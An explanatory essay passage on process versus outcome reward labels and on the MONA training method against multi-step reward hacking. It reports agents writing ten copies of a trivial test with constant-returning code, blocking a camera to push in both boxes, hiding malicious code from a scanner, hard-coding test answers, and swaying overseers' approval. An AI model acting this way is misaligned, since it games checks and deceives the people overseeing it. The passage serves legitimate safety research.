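An agent that maximizes the sum of Q-values goes to Y and loses 1/3. The Q-value of going to Y already includes the 1/2 that μ would collect there, and the next Q-value counts the reward in Y again. The advantage avoids this double counting by subtracting the 1/2 at the second step. In general, the expected sum of advantages equals the return of the agent's policy minus the return of μ. Since the return of μ is fixed, maximizing the expected sum of advantages also maximizes the agent's return.

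This holds only for the sum. An agent that takes the action with the highest advantage at each step would also go to Y, because going to Y has an advantage of 1/2 and going to X has an advantage of 0. Within a single state, advantages and Q-values always rank actions in the same order, since they differ only by V. A method that picks the best-scoring action at each step therefore gains nothing from replacing Q-values with advantages.

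Estimated advantages also need coverage. Jia and colleagues bound the regret by 2H√C · ε plus any shortfall in optimization, where ε is the root-mean-square error of the estimates on some distribution and C now compares that distribution with every possible policy.

### Why step labels can still do better in practice

Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between step labels and outcome labels probably comes from the algorithms. Fan and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their method learned far more about steps from 3,200 outcome labels than an older method did from 197,000.

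Step labels could still have a real advantage, because the theorem ignores factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, H. For one algorithm, Jia and colleagues' guarantee with total rewards requires about H³ times as much data as the known guarantee with step rewards, or 1,000 times as much for a ten-step task. These are upper bounds on the data needed, so the actual difference may be much smaller.

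The step labels in the experiments also differ from the step rewards in the theorem, which add up to the outcome. If a solution contains a mistake but reaches the right answer, a person marks the mistake, while the outcome label is the same as for a flawless solution. Step labels can therefore train a reward model to penalize mistakes that don't change the outcome label.

Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that separates the effect of label quality from the effect of how much information the labels contain. They trained reward models on identical sets of solutions, using their large process reward model as the labeller instead of people. At every amount of data, reward models trained on its step labels did best, followed by those trained on its verdict on each whole solution, and then those trained on an automatic check of the final answer. The large model's verdicts were better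 labels than the automatic check because they caught solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. Its step labels worked better still because they also showed where the first mistake was. That location adds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits for a wrong solution with ten steps, and nothing for a correct solution.

In the same experiment, Lightman and colleagues also estimated that step labels were 2.6 times as data-efficient when the labelled solutions were mostly convincing wrong ones instead of random ones. This gain comes from the choice of solutions rather than from step labels themselves, but they chose solutions this way for their large process reward model and not for the outcome reward model they compared it with.

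Xiong and colleagues' comparison suggests that, in search, label quality can matter more than whether the labels apply to steps or outcomes. The two kinds of step label differed by 8.3 points, while the better kind beat outcome labels by only 2.3 points.

None of these studies directly tests whether step labels make a reward model extrapolate better. A direct test would take two reward models that are equally accurate on familiar solutions, one trained on step labels and one on outcome labels, and compare them on unfamiliar solutions. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model was already ahead on MATH, and that lead may simply have carried over to the new exams. Uesato and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because their two reward models were within a point of each other on familiar problems. They saw no trend on harder problems, but there they compared whole systems that failed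 on most of the problems, and the process reward model had few step labels to learn from.

Such a test should also separate solutions that recombine familiar steps from solutions that contain a new kind of step. Step labels determine how to rank the solution (a1, b2) against (a2, b1), so they should help with recombined solutions even if the reward model is no better at judging a new kind of step, a3.

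## Approval of each action compared with reward for results

Developers who train an agent with a reward for each step must decide whether that reward should also reinforce the steps that led up to it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this choice in *MONA* (2025). Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to look only one step ahead, while an overseer judges where each step will lead.

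The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return through undesired behaviour that requires at least two steps. For example, an agent might block a camera and then do something the camera would have recorded.

### The two objectives

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

where v(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from the next state onwards. MONA replaces this second term with the overseer's opinion:

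r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be later, made without observing its results. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or a model.

In ordinary training, a large reward at the tenth step reinforces all ten steps, whereas in MONA it reinforces only the tenth. The agent can still learn a ten-step plan, but only if the overseer approves of each step as the agent takes it. Training on step labels doesn't impose this requirement by itself. The usual algorithms add up the step rewards, so an agent can accept a low score on one step to get higher scores later.

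### What the incentive theorem says

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the next state and the reward and approval for its current action.

Suppose a diagram has an arrow from each variable to everything it directly affects. Here, an agent has an "incentive" to control a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to something in its objective. An action affects the next state, which affects the state after that, and so on. Each of these states produces a reward, which counts towards the objective in ordinary training but doesn't count towards a MONA agent's objective for that action.

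The remaining incentive is to influence the approval itself, for instance by convincing a person that an action will turn out well. The theorem also describes only the training objective, not the trained network, so a network might carry out a multi-step hack that training never encouraged, just as the CoinRun agents ran past a coin that was their only source of reward.

An incentive also does not guarantee that an agent will act on it. In another test, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and ordinary training would have rewarded them for agreeing in advance who would win each one. Under ordinary training, they tried various ways of coordinating but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues think the training setup probably caused this.

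### An agent that wrote its own tests

The programming experiment used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and short Python problems. In the first step, the agent wrote ten tests from a description of the problem. A fixed copy of the same model scored each test by whether its input was valid and its expected output correct. In the second step, the agent wrote code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a penalty for length. No reward depended on how much of the problem the tests covered.

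The researchers told the agent that it was a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise so good at such problems that training had little to improve.

Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the writing of the tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and measured true performance with high-quality tests that the agents never saw. On average, the ordinary agents ended with the higher measured return and the MONA agents with the higher true score. The paper plots these scores as curves without giving their values.

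The tests the agents wrote began to differ before their scores did. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent wrote better code than at the start. One problem was to capitalize the first and last letters of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested nine single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a lone space. Both got some of the expected outputs wrong.

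After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, all ten tests used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. On the same problem, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent settled on repeating a test and returning a constant. Asked to remove adjacent duplicates from a list, it repeatedly tested the empty list and wrote code that always returned an empty list.

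Each copy of a trivial test is valid and correct, so the ten copies get full marks in the first step. Ordinary training reinforces them because they also make the second step easy. The length penalty of 0.002 per character also contributed, since returning the list unsorted saves eight characters, which reduces the penalty by 0.016.

The approval signal did not score good tests above trivial ones, and may have scored trivial ones slightly higher because they are easier to get right. A valid test with a wrong expected output scores 0.3 instead of 1, so a varied set of ten tests with two such mistakes averages 0.86, while ten copies of a correct trivial test average 1. The MONA agents kept writing varied tests anyway, probably because the starting model already tended to write them and the pressure to change was weak. MONA helped here by not rewarding the agent for the consequences of bad tests.

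### A camera that the agent could block

The other experiment used a four-by-four gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. The designers want one box in the hole. If the camera has a clear view, the episode ends when the first box goes in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

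The true reward gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. If the intended behaviour took 10 steps and the hack took 25, the returns would be:

| Behaviour | Measured return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Push in one box | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Block the camera, push in both boxes | **1.75** | **−0.25** |

To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for the true reward and used that policy's expected future return from each state as the approval. The overseer therefore had perfect foresight about the intended plan. They trained neural networks with each method ten times and released the data. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, extracted the final rates:

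| Training | Both boxes (hack) | One box (intended) | No box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These figures confirm what the original runs showed, but they are not an independent replication, because Heath didn't repeat the full training.

MONA might have succeeded simply because it steered the agent away from ever trying the hack. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started some runs from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that the change in incentives matters, at least when the approval is perfect.

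Agents that optimized more steps ahead blocked the camera more often. When blocking it took two or three boxes instead of one, hacking began only at longer horizons. A developer who doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes can't use this result to choose a safe horizon and would have to guess cautiously.

Farquhar and colleagues don't prove that a short horizon rules out hacks that take many steps. If the first step of a hack earns a high reward, a short-sighted agent may take it by accident and then find that the remaining steps fall within its horizon. They also construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, so a longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return.

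### How the two signals score an unfamiliar plan

The two signals can agree on everything familiar and still disagree about a new plan. Suppose that options A, B and D from the four-option example now take two steps to reach. D is still worth −10, but the measured result gives it 2, as Candidate 1 did. The agent scores its first step in one of three ways:

| First step | True result | Measured result | Careful overseer's forecast | Approval model's score |
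|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for A (familiar) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head for B (familiar) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set up D (new) | −10 | **2** | 0 | **1.5** |

All three signals give the familiar steps the same scores. An agent trained on measured results will set up D once it discovers the reward for D, and its regret will be 11. Setting up D needs no merit of its own, because its score depends only on what it leads to.

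An agent trained on the careful overseer's forecasts heads for A. The overseer doesn't have to know that D is harmful, as long as they see no use in setting it up. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns money by sending out malicious code while a scanner checks its messages. Ordinary training could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Even if nobody has thought of compression as a risk, compressing the code earns no extra approval under MONA, because it doesn't look more useful to the overseer.

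This protection depends on the overseer's forecast for the new step. People can't rate every action in a long training run, so developers would probably train an approval model on a sample of ratings. If the sample contains only steps towards A and B, the ratings don't determine whether the new step should score 0 or 1.5. Like any other learned reward, the approval model can therefore be wrong about actions outside its training data, and here it produces the same regret of 11 as the measured result.

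Approval changes how many errors a harmful plan requires. With outcome rewards, one overrated result can reinforce every step that led to it. With approval, each step must score higher than the alternatives at that point. Suppose an approval model has a 10% chance of overrating any given unfamiliar step enough for the agent to choose it. If the errors were independent, the model would overrate all three steps of a given unfamiliar three-step plan 0.1% of the time.

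That calculation is optimistic for two reasons. A model that scores one step of a plan wrongly will probably score related steps wrongly too. The agent also searches for high scores, and among 20 unfamiliar actions there is an 88% chance that the model scores at least one too high. So a short-sighted agent will often find single actions that the model scores too high, even if the agent rarely completes a particular long plan.

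*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a chatbot against a learned model that scores each reply in a conversation. When training covered only one reply at a time, the scores kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark improved and then declined, so optimizing single replies was not enough to prevent overoptimization of the learned score. Training over whole simulated conversations produced similar curves and some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions in one reply.

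Heath tried learned approval in the camera gridworld, training two simple classifiers on sampled behaviour to predict whether an action belonged to the intended plan or to the hack. The difference between their predictions served as the approval. The best calibrated version never hacked, but it succeeded, by pushing in exactly one box, only 11.9% of the time.

An agent that usually fails to move a box into the hole has little chance to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. This agent trained for 1,536 steps, possibly as few as 31 episodes, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment. Most of Heath's configurations also had only one run. Heath notes that longer training could produce either the intended behaviour or the hack.

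### When approval depends on results

Developers might try to improve an overseer's forecasts by checking what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in another language-model task. After the agent's first step, a frozen model finished the task, and the researchers used the reward it received as the approval for that step. The agent quickly learned to write a first step that led the frozen model to complete the hack.

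If the frozen model in the example above takes D whenever somebody has set it up, the approval for setting up D is 2, the same as the measured result. The agent no longer has a reason to cooperate with its future self, but it has the same reason to cooperate with the frozen model. The researchers in the previous section used this rollout method to label reasoning steps.

Approval can be based on a pure forecast, an observed result, or many things in between, and Farquhar and colleagues rank six methods roughly by safety. In the safest, the overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. In the next, which the main experiments used, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent. The least safe method is ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent finishes the task in the real environment and approval is calculated from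 the rewards it receives.

Between these extremes, the overseer could pay a prediction market or a research team for better forecasts, but greater accuracy can make things worse. Traders who correctly predict that D will score 2 may have no reason to mention that nobody would want D. An overseer who passes on their forecast as approval will train the agent to set up D. Because even a perfect forecast of a flawed score has the same flaws as the score, the forecast has to be about whether the action serves the overseer's aims.

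This is also why approval avoids the assumptions of Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe theorem, which concerns objectives that depend only on outcomes. Approval loses that advantage as it comes to depend on the outcomes the agent achieves.

### How good the forecasts must be

Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in the camera gridworld to see how much foresight the overseer needed. With more noise, the agents had to optimize over a longer horizon to solve the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. But the researchers could find that horizon because they saw which agents hacked, and MONA is intended for cases where the overseer can't detect hacking.

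Agents trained with no approval at all needed a longer horizon to get a box into the hole, but they hacked less than agents whose approval had noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly the reward for a whole box. So in this environment, accurate approval mainly made the agent competent, while the short horizon kept it from hacking.

The noise in this test was random, but the errors of a real overseer or approval model are likely to be systematic. An overseer who consistently preferred impressive-looking actions would push the agent toward them throughout training, whereas random errors have no consistent direction. Good results with noisy approval therefore don't imply that the method tolerates a biased overseer.

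### Single-step errors and good plans forgone

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the second step of the programming task, the agent could read its tests and write code that lists the expected answer to each. The length penalty, which is not part of MONA, discourages this because 500 characters of code lose as much reward as passing every test adds. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, modern AI agents often hard-code solutions to the automated tests that check their work.

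Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They acknowledge that the right size is uncertain. It depends on the agent, because a single message or command from a very capable one might do serious damage.

The method also has a drawback when the agent's unfamiliar plan is a good one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Discouraging such a move in Go would weaken the program's play with no benefit in return, because the reward for winning is exactly right. When the reward is imperfect, a plan that nobody understands may be a good idea that people missed or a bad idea that the reward overrates because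 it is unfamiliar, and MONA discourages both.

The agent can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the return an expert would get from the next state onwards, a perfectly optimized MONA agent earns at least as much measured return as the expert. Suppose the expert is the policy μ from the two-room example in the last section, which takes the worse option in either room. Forecasts based on μ's behaviour favour room Y, so the MONA agent goes there and gets 2/3. That is more than the 0 the expert gets in room X, but less than the 1 the agent could have got in room X.

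The main dispute is whether this is good enough for very capable systems. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, an essay about the same idea under an earlier name, Byrnes accepts that it solves one problem. Ordinary training reinforces an agent's small, unnoticed attempts to gain power if they help it succeed, but approval given before an action takes effect does not. Byrnes expects the agent to learn to propose steps that look better than they are and to justify them with increasingly manipulative explanations, but considers this much less dangerous than an agent that learns to escape control.

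Byrnes has two larger objections. The first is that the method lets the agent think for hours before it proposes a step, and training rewards it for planning well during that time. Such an agent could learn goals that nobody intended and propose a harmless-looking step that serves them. The second objection, which Byrnes holds more strongly, is that an agent limited to steps whose value people can see in advance might be unable to do anything important. Byrnes bases this judgement on the expectation that advanced AI will learn mostly by reinforcement, using a model of its environment, and says the judgement may not apply to systems built on language models.
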